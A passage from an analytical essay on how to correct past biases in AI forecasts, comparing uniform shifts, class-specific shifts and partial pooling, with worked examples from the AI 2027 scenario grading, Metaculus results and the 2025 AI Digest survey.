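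Productivity has risen most in work where managers can easily measure results. Stanford HAI reports gains of 26% in software development and 14% to 15% in customer support, but smaller gains in tasks that need deeper reasoning. To get similar benefits elsewhere, a company may have to change who does what and who checks the results. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* says AI's effect on national productivity may become clearer once more companies have built AI into their ordinary procedures. Companies pay for AI as soon as they begin to experiment, so AI vendors' revenue can rise long before their customers' output does.

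Some of AI's value may never show up in sales or GDP, because GDP mainly counts what people pay and most generative AI tools are free or nearly free. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was giving American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it.

Economic statistics also arrive late and are then revised. The economist Alex Imas had written that productivity gains from AI were not yet visible in national data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the figures, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were starting to show. A forecaster who measures past errors too soon may therefore correct for a shortfall that later revisions remove.

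### Patel's remark

Patel's remark that AI becomes useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict is therefore half right at best. If usefulness is measured by what customers pay, revenue has grown faster than even people with short timelines predicted. AI 2027, one of the fastest well-known scenarios, still gave a revenue figure for September 2026 that was far too low. Epoch AI thought the 2025 survey results mostly supported Patel, but treated revenue as a possible counterexample for the same reason.

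The evidence so far fits his remark if usefulness means higher output across the economy or large numbers of displaced workers. The evidence on use at work is mixed, since the share of work hours assisted by AI was higher than the panel forecast but grew more slowly.

His explanation has held up better than the remark. He thinks companies concentrate their training on checkable tasks, and programming is a clear example. Coding agents have sold rapidly while most other work has changed slowly, which is roughly what his explanation would predict. He seems to have underestimated how much people would pay for a narrow set of skills.

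The 2025 survey could have tested Patel's account more directly, because it asked people both when they expected machines to outperform humans at everything and what they expected to happen in 2025. If Patel is right, people with short timelines should have been more accurate about benchmarks, and people with long timelines more accurate about real-world effects. Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. People with long timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. The published comparison does not separate benchmarks from real-world effects, so this prediction remains untested.

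AI revenue can't keep growing so much faster than economic output for long. You and Bye calculate that if the leading companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast. Either revenue growth will slow sharply before then or AI will have reshaped the economy. A forecaster who keeps raising revenue forecasts because past ones were too low, while leaving economic growth forecasts unchanged because past ones were about right, will eventually be wrong about at least one of them.

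## A single shift applied to every forecast

A uniform shift could improve AI forecasts even though they have missed in both directions. If the forecasts that were too low missed by more than the ones that were too high, raising all of them could reduce the total error. The effect would depend on the size of the shift, the mix of questions, and what "the same shift" means for things as different as a test score and a date.

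### Four ways to shift everything

For probabilities and test scores, the forecaster can add a constant on the log-odds scale. Adding 0.69 doubles the odds, which turns 2.3% into 4.5%, 50% into 67% and 90% into 95%. For quantities such as revenue, the natural equivalent is to multiply by a constant. Raising every figure by 25% would have turned the superforecasters' $90 billion revenue forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic into $112.5 billion.

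A single shift can change the wait until each forecast date by the same proportion. In January 2027, cutting every wait by a fifth would move a forecast of January 2032 to January 2031, and a forecast of January 2047 to January 2043. Subtracting the same number of years from every date would be cruder, since subtracting six years would move the January 2032 forecast to January 2026, which would already have passed.

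Someone who has written a whole scenario can also speed it up or slow it down. At 75% of the original pace, an event forecast for three years after the start happens after four. The same slowdown applied to every forecast changes fast-growing quantities far more than slow-growing ones. Over two years, revenue that triples annually grows ninefold at full pace and about fivefold at 75%. An economy that grows 2.5% a year ends up 5.1% larger at full pace and 3.8% larger at 75%.

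### When a shift helps

Let b be a class's bias and v the variance of its errors around that bias. The average squared error is then b² + v. Adding a to every forecast takes a off every signed error, so the average squared error becomes

(b − a)² + v.

This is an improvement only if (b − a)² is less than b², which simplifies to

a(a − 2b) < 0.

An upward shift a therefore improves forecasts in a class with bias b only if a is between 0 and 2b. The best choice is a = b. At a = 2b, the forecasts are too high by as much as they were too low before, so the shift achieves nothing, and a larger shift makes them worse. So an upward shift harms every class whose bias is less than half the shift, including classes with zero or negative bias.

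Suppose four classes of forecasting questions are the same size and have the invented biases below, measured in log-odds for percentages and natural logarithms for quantities. The average bias is 0.3. Raising every forecast by that amount turns a 50% forecast into 57% and multiplies a revenue forecast by 1.35.

| Class | Bias | Squared bias | Bias after the shift | Squared bias after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
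| Benchmarks | +1.0 | 1.00 | +0.7 | 0.49 |
| Revenue | +0.5 | 0.25 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| Use at work | +0.1 | 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Robots | −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.7 | 0.49 |
| Total | | 1.42 | | 1.06 |

The shift reduces total error by a quarter, so it passes an overall test, but it triples the error in the robot forecasts. Forecasts of use at work were too low by less than half the shift, so applying all of it makes them worse too.

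The best uniform shift is always the average bias, so no other single number would do better here. The differences between classes remain after the shift. The average depends on the mix of questions. If five of every eight questions were about benchmarks and one was about each of the other three classes, the best shift would be 0.65. The total would fall by more than half, while the robot figure would grow nearly sevenfold.

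The uniform shift does slightly better when errors are squared, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. In the earlier example of a mathematics benchmark and parcel robots, raising both forecasts by five points leaves the total miss at 30 points but reduces the sum of the squared misses from 500 to 450.

If a class of forecasts has no bias, any shift makes it less accurate. Forecasts from panels that expected AI to have little effect on jobs and growth by now seem roughly unbiased. The 2016 survey of AI researchers was also roughly unbiased as a whole, since Levermore found that lengthening or shortening every predicted wait made its forecasts worse. A shift estimated from all 69 questions in the Metaculus tournament would not have helped the tournament's benchmark forecasts either, because it would have been small and, if anything, downward.

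### AI 2027 as a practical case

The fullest attempt to apply one correction to every forecast concerns a single scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might develop, with figures for test scores, computing power, revenue and much else. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

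To update the forecast, the forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and if so, estimates how fast they are moving relative to it. The forecaster then rescales the remaining timeline by the same factor. Lower-than-predicted company valuations in 2025 can therefore delay the predicted date of superintelligence.

The factor is the pace multiplier, m. If reality takes ten months to cover what the scenario covered in six, m is 0.6. The new date for a later milestone is

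start + (scenario date − start) / m.

The scenario came out in April 2025 and places automated coding at the beginning of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 28, which moves automated coding to the middle of 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions in February 2026. When they averaged within each category and then across categories, the pace was 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures were higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace.

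They preferred the category averages because their main uncertainty was how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI, and they could track capabilities directly. That is a reasonable argument for giving computing power less than half the weight. But averaging across categories gives AI's contribution to AI research as much weight as all seven computing predictions together, even though nobody can observe that contribution directly.

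The choice substantially affects the predicted date of automated coding. The table shows the formula applied to each figure and to the results of a second grading in August.

| Pace estimate | Pace | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| February, lowest category-based figure | 58% | April 2028 |
| February, highest category-based figure | 66% | November 2027 |
| February, mean of individual predictions | 75% | End of July 2027 |
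| February, median of individual predictions | 84% | End of April 2027 |
| August, low end | 70% | End of September 2027 |
| August, high end | 90% | March 2027 |

The February figures alone span almost a year, though they all come from the same 15 predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on about 65%, then adjusted again because they expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. That moved their forecast for automated coding from late 2027 to mid-2028, and for superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030. The second adjustment was about as large as the difference between the competing averages.

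### What the average contained

The categories had moved at very different speeds. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was further off, with a best actual score of 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85%.

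AI's contribution to research came out lowest, at 17% of the predicted pace. In comments on a post at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, Kokotajlo explained that the figure was low because he and his colleagues had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. A trial by METR had since found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Kokotajlo thought AI's contribution had grown at close to the expected speed since the scenario was written, rather than at 17% of it, but from a lower starting point.

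If a forecast has the right growth rate but the wrong starting level, the right correction is a fixed delay, not a pace multiplier. Suppose a scenario starts some quantity at 2 and doubles it every six months, while the real quantity starts at 1 and doubles just as often. Reality is always six months behind. After one year the real quantity has reached 4, which the scenario reached in six months, so the measured pace is 50%. After two years it has reached 16, which took the scenario 18 months, so the measured pace is 75%, although the growth rate never changed. A forecaster who applied the 50% figure to a milestone due after two years would expect it after four, but it would arrive after two and a half.

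An error in the forecast itself can also affect the measured pace. By February, the 80% time horizon had moved at 66% of the pace on the scenario's originally published graph. That graph contained a mistake, though, and the pace was 104% when measured against a central version of the scenario's model. Adjusting the scenario's later dates by the first figure would delay them, while using the second would make them slightly earlier.

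Other categories changed quickly. In February, Lifland put valuation at 44% of the predicted pace, but a few months later, in his comments at Second Thoughts, he thought it was about on trend. Revenue had moved further ahead. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Some of that rise may reflect changes to the list of predictions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one about SWE-bench Verified. It also began to estimate AI's contribution to research separately for public models and for companies' internal models. Both estimates still lagged well behind most other measures.

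The forecast of public concern about AI had the largest error. The survey the group had chosen showed no rise, although the group's members thought people were paying more attention to AI than a year before. Public opinion has little direct bearing on how soon AI can write software, but a low score on that question lowers the average and delays the predicted date of automated coding.

The scenario's revenue figure for September 2026 was already far too low, and running the whole scenario at 75% of its pace would have made it even lower.

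### Correcting the scenario or its authors

A pace below 100% doesn't mean that AI 2027's writers were too optimistic, because their median forecasts were later than the dates in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. If that is right, events should move more slowly than the story about four times out of five.

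In early 2026, the correction to the AI 2027 scenario and the correction to its authors' own forecasts had opposite signs. At 65% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in 2028 instead of early 2027. Over the same months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from the five and a half months they had previously assumed. Anyone who delayed the authors' current forecasts after reading that AI 2027 was too fast would have moved them in the wrong direction.

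The forecasters themselves gave the multiplier little weight. In August, Kokotajlo shortened his forecast by one month because of the 75% estimate, but he otherwise relied mostly on a model that used time horizons, revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for automated coding of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). These medians differed by up to 26 months, even though all three forecasters had seen the same grading.

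By November, Lifland and colleagues had a much larger reason to change their minds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

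Their forecast of 2027 for AI that can replace the best human researchers assumes nobody deliberately slows development. This is a harder milestone than automated coding, for which Lifland's median forecast had been 2030 three months earlier. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

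In November, Lifland and colleagues also put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario, which would be a pace of about 125%. The corresponding category had the lowest result in the February grading, at 17%. The two figures rest on different evidence and may not measure quite the same thing, but a single multiplier from February or August would not have predicted the change. It assumes that progress keeps a constant pace relative to the scenario, so it cannot account for an acceleration.

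### Panels and company leaders

A uniform shift also has to suit forecasters who err in different directions. In Todd's comparison, panels expected AI progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. He judged AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress than occurred.

By October 2026, about three of his own informal forecasts from March 2025 were on track, and three or four were too slow. Three of his five formal forecasts had stayed within his stated ranges. The other two predicted top scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, and the best scores passed both a year early.

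Todd's early forecasts underestimated progress partly because it had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether it would stay fast. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A reader who still corrected them for his early errors would have counted the acceleration twice.

His rule for company leaders turns six months into six to 18, so it multiplies the predicted wait by one to three. Suppose a leader predicts an event in six months, a panel predicts it in 30, and it happens after 12. No single change to the waits would improve both forecasts, because the leader's is too short and the panel's is too long. Halving both would cut the panel's error from 18 months to three but raise the leader's from six to nine. Doubling both would make the leader exactly right but raise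 the panel's error to 48 months.

Even if everyone were forecasting the same benchmark, a uniform shift estimated from published predictions would depend on the mix of executive and survey forecasts, and it would fit neither group well. Readers usually know who made a forecast, so they have little reason to ignore that information.

Todd's rule is also limited because it comes from recent statements about AI by people who run AI companies. It doesn't cover the car executives of the 2010s, whose promises about self-driving vehicles failed much more badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record for prominent AI predictions. By September the site had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and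 that agents would join the workforce, both in 2025.

The site's results can't be used to estimate a shift, because five predictions is a very small sample and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones. It also grades them as hits or misses, which doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true six months late from one that is decades too early. The results are compatible with Todd's rule for some of these predictions but not for others.

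### The defence of a single number

A uniform shift is still defensible when many forecasts depend on the same wrong assumption. A reader's comment on the February grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's older forecast of how much computation advanced AI would need and when developers could afford it. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

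Errors in an annual growth rate compound. Over five years, growth of 200% a year multiplies efficiency by 243, while growth of 30% multiplies it by less than four. Every forecast that relied on the slower figure would have been too late, whether it concerned mathematics, programming or AI research, so a shift towards earlier dates would have improved all of them.

Raising every forecast by the same amount would have made Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices less accurate, because they were already about right. It would have been better to correct the assumption about algorithms and recalculate everything that depended on it. The resulting changes go in one direction but can differ in size. This method requires a forecast that shows how it was calculated, which a survey median doesn't.

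Revenue offers some evidence that one cause of error can affect more than forecasts of test scores. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If that relationship held, a forecaster who underestimated capabilities would underestimate revenue too. The group doubted that it would hold for long, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies devote to customers. It assumed that annual revenue growth would slow from the recent tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold.

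The main disagreement over the November forecasts is now how far the common cause extends. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that METR's findings are evidence about the automation of AI research but denies that they are much evidence about AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. People who expect that milestone to be far away usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and faster progress inside an AI company does not show they are wrong. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

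His objection applies to more than superintelligence. A surprise about AI research is a reason to move the forecast dates of things that AI research can produce by itself. Moving the date for household robots by the same proportion requires a further argument that better AI research would solve the problems of robot hands, data and manufacturing about as quickly.

Politics and culture seem even further removed. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) concludes that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), held up and that most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Since one person made all these predictions in one document, differences between forecasters cannot explain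 the contrast.

The other defence is statistical. A separate shift for each class may be better in principle, but the forecaster has to estimate it, and with few past questions the estimate can be worse than a common one. Let the variance of individual errors be v, with n past questions in each class and N in total. If the errors are independent, a class's own average misses its true bias by an expected squared amount of v/n. The pooled average misses it by

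v/N + (difference between the class's bias and the average bias)².

The pooled shift is better when this second figure is smaller. For the four classes in the table above, with v equal to 1 and two past questions in each class, the pooled shift is better for any class whose bias is within about 0.61 of the average. That includes revenue and use at work, which are each 0.2 away. Benchmarks and robots are each 0.7 away, so separate shifts are better for them even with so little data. With 20 questions in each class, the limit falls to about 0.19, and separate shifts become slightly better for revenue and use at work too.

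A surprise that affects every question in the same year makes both uniform and domain-specific estimates less reliable, because adding more questions from that year does not average it out. A real forecaster also doesn't know the true biases that determine which adjustment works better. With only two questions about robots, an estimated bias far from the average may be due to chance, so partial pooling moves that estimate part of the way toward the average.

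## Separate shifts for each class and partial pooling

To estimate a class-specific shift, a forecaster puts the signed errors from the class's resolved questions on one scale and averages them. With only a few questions, the average can depend mostly on luck.

In the 2025 survey of 421 people, the average error across the five benchmark questions depends heavily on Cybench. The median forecast's errors in log-odds were +1.03 on Cybench, +0.57 on OSWorld, +0.03 on FrontierMath and −0.55 on SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so log-odds don't work there, but the logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast is +0.03. The average of the five is +0.22, enough to raise a 50% forecast to 55%. Without Cybench, the average would be +0.02.

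The errors have a standard deviation of 0.60, so their average has a standard error of 0.60/√5, or 0.27. A panel with no bias could easily have produced an average of +0.22.

Even a real bias b may be too small to correct. An uncorrected forecast has an expected squared error of b² + σ², where σ² is the variance written as v in the previous section. Adding the average of n past errors removes the bias but brings in the average's own error, so the figure becomes σ²/n + σ². The separate shift therefore helps, on average, only if

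n > σ²/b².

With a bias of 0.22 and a σ of 0.60, that takes eight questions. With a bias half as large it takes 30.

Occasional huge misses make a class's shift even harder to estimate. In the 2019 Metaculus tournament, according to Open Philanthropy, forecasts that were too high tended to be far too high, with outcomes falling below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. When errors are this large, two questions out of ten can determine whether a class's forecasts are shifted up or down.

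### How partial pooling sets the weights

Partial pooling starts from the assumption that the classes are related. Their true biases differ, but they scatter around an overall mean μ with a standard deviation of τ. A class's observed average, ē, differs from its true bias by chance, with a variance of σ²/n. The correction is a compromise,

w·ē + (1 − w)·μ,

and the only question is how large to make w. If the forecaster relies on the class's own average, chance causes the error. If the forecaster relies on the overall mean, the error comes from real differences between classes. The expected squared error of the correction is

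w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

This is smallest where wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

As n grows, w approaches 1 and the class's shift depends more on its own record. If τ is zero, all classes have the same bias, w is zero and every class gets the uniform shift. If τ is very large, other classes provide no information and every class gets a separate shift. People who disagree about whether to use a uniform shift or fully separate shifts are in effect disagreeing about the size of τ.

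Fairall and Glinnan (2026) reach the same weight in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, as a special case of a method for economists who combine studies from different places. They point out that a noisier group average moves further towards the overall mean and also counts for less in calculating it. When the forecaster has no prior view of μ, each class's share in the estimate of μ is proportional to its w.

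### A worked example

Suppose three classes have the invented records below, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

| Class | Past questions | Own average error | Weight on own average | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 10 | +0.5 | 0.71 | +0.36 |
| Economic effects | 4 | −0.3 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Robots | 2 | −0.6 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

For robots, σ²/n is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25, so the weight is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The overall mean is

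(0.71 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.3 − 0.33 × 0.6) / (0.71 + 0.50 + 0.33),

which is almost exactly zero. The robot correction is therefore a third of −0.6. Robot forecasts missed by twice as much as economic ones, but their correction is only slightly larger because it comes from two questions.

Classes with little data gain most from partial pooling. Even after allowing for uncertainty about the overall mean, it cuts the expected squared error of the robot correction from 0.50 to 0.24. The benchmark correction's error falls only from 0.10 to 0.08.

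In practice nobody knows τ, and the corrections depend on it heavily.

| Assumed τ | Benchmarks | Economic effects | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform shift) | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | +0.36 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.45 | −0.26 | −0.43 |
| Unlimited (separate shifts) | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

At a τ of 0.25 the method raises robot forecasts very slightly, although the only two robot questions suggest lowering them.

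A forecaster can estimate τ by comparing the spread of the class averages with the spread expected from chance alone. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) notes that this one estimate is enough to work out the weight for every class. A standard version of the calculation gives a τ of about 0.37 here. But if all three classes had the same true bias, chance would still spread their averages this widely about one time in five, so these records cannot rule out the uniform shift. Fairall and Glinnan recommend reporting results for a range of pooling strengths, as the table does.

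The overall mean is also uncertain when there are only a few classes. With a τ of 0.5, its standard error in this example is 0.40, larger than any of the corrections. A forecaster who doubts that people misjudge AI in general can account for that doubt by shrinking the mean itself towards zero.

Partial pooling is expected to do worse than a class's own average if the class's true bias is more than about √(2τ² + σ²/n) from the overall mean. For the robot class, that distance is 1.0, or twice τ. The bias in executives' promises about unbuilt self-driving cars may have been that far from the bias in other AI forecasts. If so, pooling those promises with forecasts of test scores would have left most of their error uncorrected.

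Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 raise the same problem, because each of the five areas has only two tasks. With the σ and τ used above, two thirds of the correction for each area would come from the overall mean. The early successes in mathematics that she described in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) would therefore raise her forecast for organising a wedding, even though she thought agents were too unreliable for that large a project. When a forecaster has a reason like that in advance, it is better to pull each class towards a value predicted from the reason than towards a single mean. For AI, that value might be predicted from how easily a computer can check the results.

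### Errors with a common cause

So far the calculation has treated every question as independent evidence. If each pair of errors in a class has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That is the variance an average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors would have, so this smaller number should replace n in the weight.

The correlation comes from whatever the questions have in common. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for several people who forecast the same quantity. Part of the outcome surprises all of them, and the correlation ρ between their errors is the variance of that shared surprise divided by the total variance of an error. The same reasoning applies to several benchmarks in one year, where the shared surprise might be a new model that raises every score.

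If shared surprises account for 30% of the variance, ten questions count as 2.7 independent ones, four count as 2.1 and two count as 1.5. Questions from that year can never count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many there are. In the worked example, the benchmark correction falls from +0.36 to +0.16. The other two corrections hardly change, because their own averages now count for less but the overall mean has dropped below zero, and the two effects nearly cancel.

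The table applies partial pooling to Prieto's four category averages from the Metaculus tournament. His confidence interval for benchmarks implies that individual percentiles had a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the table uses that figure for all four categories. τ is estimated from the averages, and the correlations are assumptions.

| Correlation within a category | Estimated τ, in percentile points | Pooled benchmark average |
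|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 41 |

An average above 50 means the forecasts were too low. Pooling barely changes Prieto's figure of 63 if the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.3, pooling reverses the benchmark correction, so it would lower forecasts that were already too low in the tournament.

That reversal happens because the other three categories lower the overall mean to about 37. Two of them are hardware and counts of research papers, and Prieto doubted that he could learn much about AI progress from either. Pooling makes sense only among classes whose errors could plausibly be similar. If a forecaster includes supercomputer performance, it will affect the forecast for a mathematics test.

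A surprise that moves every class average by the same amount makes the overall mean wrong but doesn't change the differences between classes.

### Testing the 2023 rule on the 2025 survey

Class-specific shifts should be tested on questions that were not used to estimate them. Prieto's 2023 results suggest raising benchmark forecasts and lowering economic ones. This rule could be tested on the 2025 survey, which came later and covered both classes.

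AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran the survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited people through Twitter, its mailing list and its own networks. Respondents saw the current value of each quantity and forecast its value at the end of 2025, and they could skip any question.

The 2023 results show the direction of the shift but not its size, so the test has to assume a size. The table uses 0.3, in log-odds for percentages and in natural logarithms for RE-Bench and revenue.

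| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Forecast raised by 0.3 | Forecast under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
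| AI revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +0.64 | $21.6 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Public concern | 2% | 0.625% | −1.18 | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Revenue is the combined annualised figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and public concern is the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem.

The rule improves the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, which were well below the results. It worsens the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, which were almost exactly right, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified.

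The rule shifts the revenue forecast in the wrong direction. The unshifted error is ln(30.4/16), or 0.642, and its square is 0.41. Raising the log forecast by 0.3 reduces the error to 0.342 and its square to 0.12, while lowering it by 0.3 increases the error to 0.942 and its square to 0.89.

| Sum of squared errors | No shift | Everything raised by 0.3 | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
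| Revenue | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Total for these six | 2.09 | 1.59 | 2.36 |
| Public concern | 1.39 | 2.18 | 0.77 |
| Total for all seven | 3.48 | 3.77 | 3.13 |

On the first six questions, the uniform shift does best and the rule does worse than leaving the forecasts unadjusted. Adding public concern reverses the order, so the rule does best.

Prieto's tournament had no questions about public opinion, so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. He did suggest that attention to AI might lag behind its benchmark scores, so the table lowers the public concern forecast. If the rule leaves that forecast unchanged, its total for all seven is 3.74, slightly better than the uniform shift and worse than no shift. Public concern was the worst miss of the seven in log-odds, but it was off by less than 1.4 percentage points, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number.

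The assumed size of 0.3 favors the uniform shift because it is close to the average error on the first six questions, +0.29. A uniform shift of more than about 0.58 would have made the forecasts on those six worse overall. The comparison between the two corrections depends less on the assumed size. Among the six, they differ only on revenue, where any upward shift beats a downward shift of the same size.

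### Starting figures and other weaknesses

The organisers caused part of the revenue error. They gave respondents figures that add up to $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI number was from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would turn $6.4 billion into $21.8 billion. The error would then have been +0.33 instead of +0.64. The 2023 rule would still have been the worst of the three on the first six questions, with a total of 1.87 against 1.79 for no shift and 1.47 for the uniform shift.

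Even so, the error went beyond the median forecast. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals for revenue, and only 58% of those intervals contained the outcome.

The Cybench forecast had the same problem. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain in log-odds, their median would have been about 71%, which removes two fifths of the error. Raising all five benchmark forecasts by 0.3 would then have made them slightly less accurate overall. A forecaster who estimates a class shift from misses like these will be correcting for wrong starting figures in new forecasts that may have accurate ones.

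The outcome data are also incomplete. The RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and nobody had evaluated some of the strongest models on it. The Cybench result covers 39 of 40 tasks.

The biggest limitation is that the rule came from the errors of Metaculus forecasters, who answered the tournament questions between 2019 and 2023, and not from those of the survey's respondents. Most of the survey's unusually bullish respondents had some experience in AI, typically five years or less. Even on Metaculus, the bias depended on the group. Open Philanthropy's appendix finds no evidence of bias in either direction on an earlier set of 34 resolved AI questions, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts.

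Seven questions are also very few, and they were not independent. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to most of the others.

Four more survey questions, which fit neither side of the rule, asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models in cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, and the other three levels all rose, by Epoch AI's count. The median forecasts for those three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons. If the questions were independent, these forecasts implied about a 12% chance that all three would rise, so they look somewhat low.

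The 2023 rule would raise these forecasts and improve them if the questions are classed as measures of capability, but would lower them and make them worse if the questions are classed as effects on the world. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the weapons question to have no answer because OpenAI had redefined the category, but Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original standard.

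### Cotra's 2025 forecasts

A correction based on one person's own record avoids the problem of different forecasters. Ajeya Cotra answered the same survey on 13 December 2024 and finished third in accuracy among the respondents. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she called her errors the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

The 2023 rule would have made most of her forecasts worse. It would have raised her benchmark forecasts, which were already too high except on FrontierMath, and lowered her revenue forecast, which was already only slightly more than half the actual figure. Only her forecasts for FrontierMath and public concern would have moved in the right direction. FrontierMath was unusual because OpenAI announced o3's jump from about 2% to 24% roughly a week after she answered.

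She first thought she had missed on the revenue question because she misread it. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12, and she thought she had forecast total revenue for 2025, which turned out to be very close to her $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth factor, so a misreading didn't explain the miss. Applying her factor to a starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which would have been much closer.

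She felt that she had made the conventional mistakes in earlier years, but she had not written down clear predictions, so nobody can check. She therefore has only one year of recorded errors. Using those errors to correct her 2026 forecasts would have meant raising the revenue forecast and lowering the benchmark forecasts. Raising her $110 billion revenue forecast for December 2026 would probably have made it more accurate. But if her March guess in Planned Obsolescence is right, her January forecast of the time horizon was already far too low, and lowering it would have made it less accurate.

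Staff at the AI Futures Project had a similar reversal. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them scored well in the 2025 survey, and each did worst on a question where they expected too much progress (RE-Bench for two of them, SWE-bench Verified for the third). A few months later, the project wrote that agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. In response to Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo, one of the three, lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one.

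### Discounting old errors

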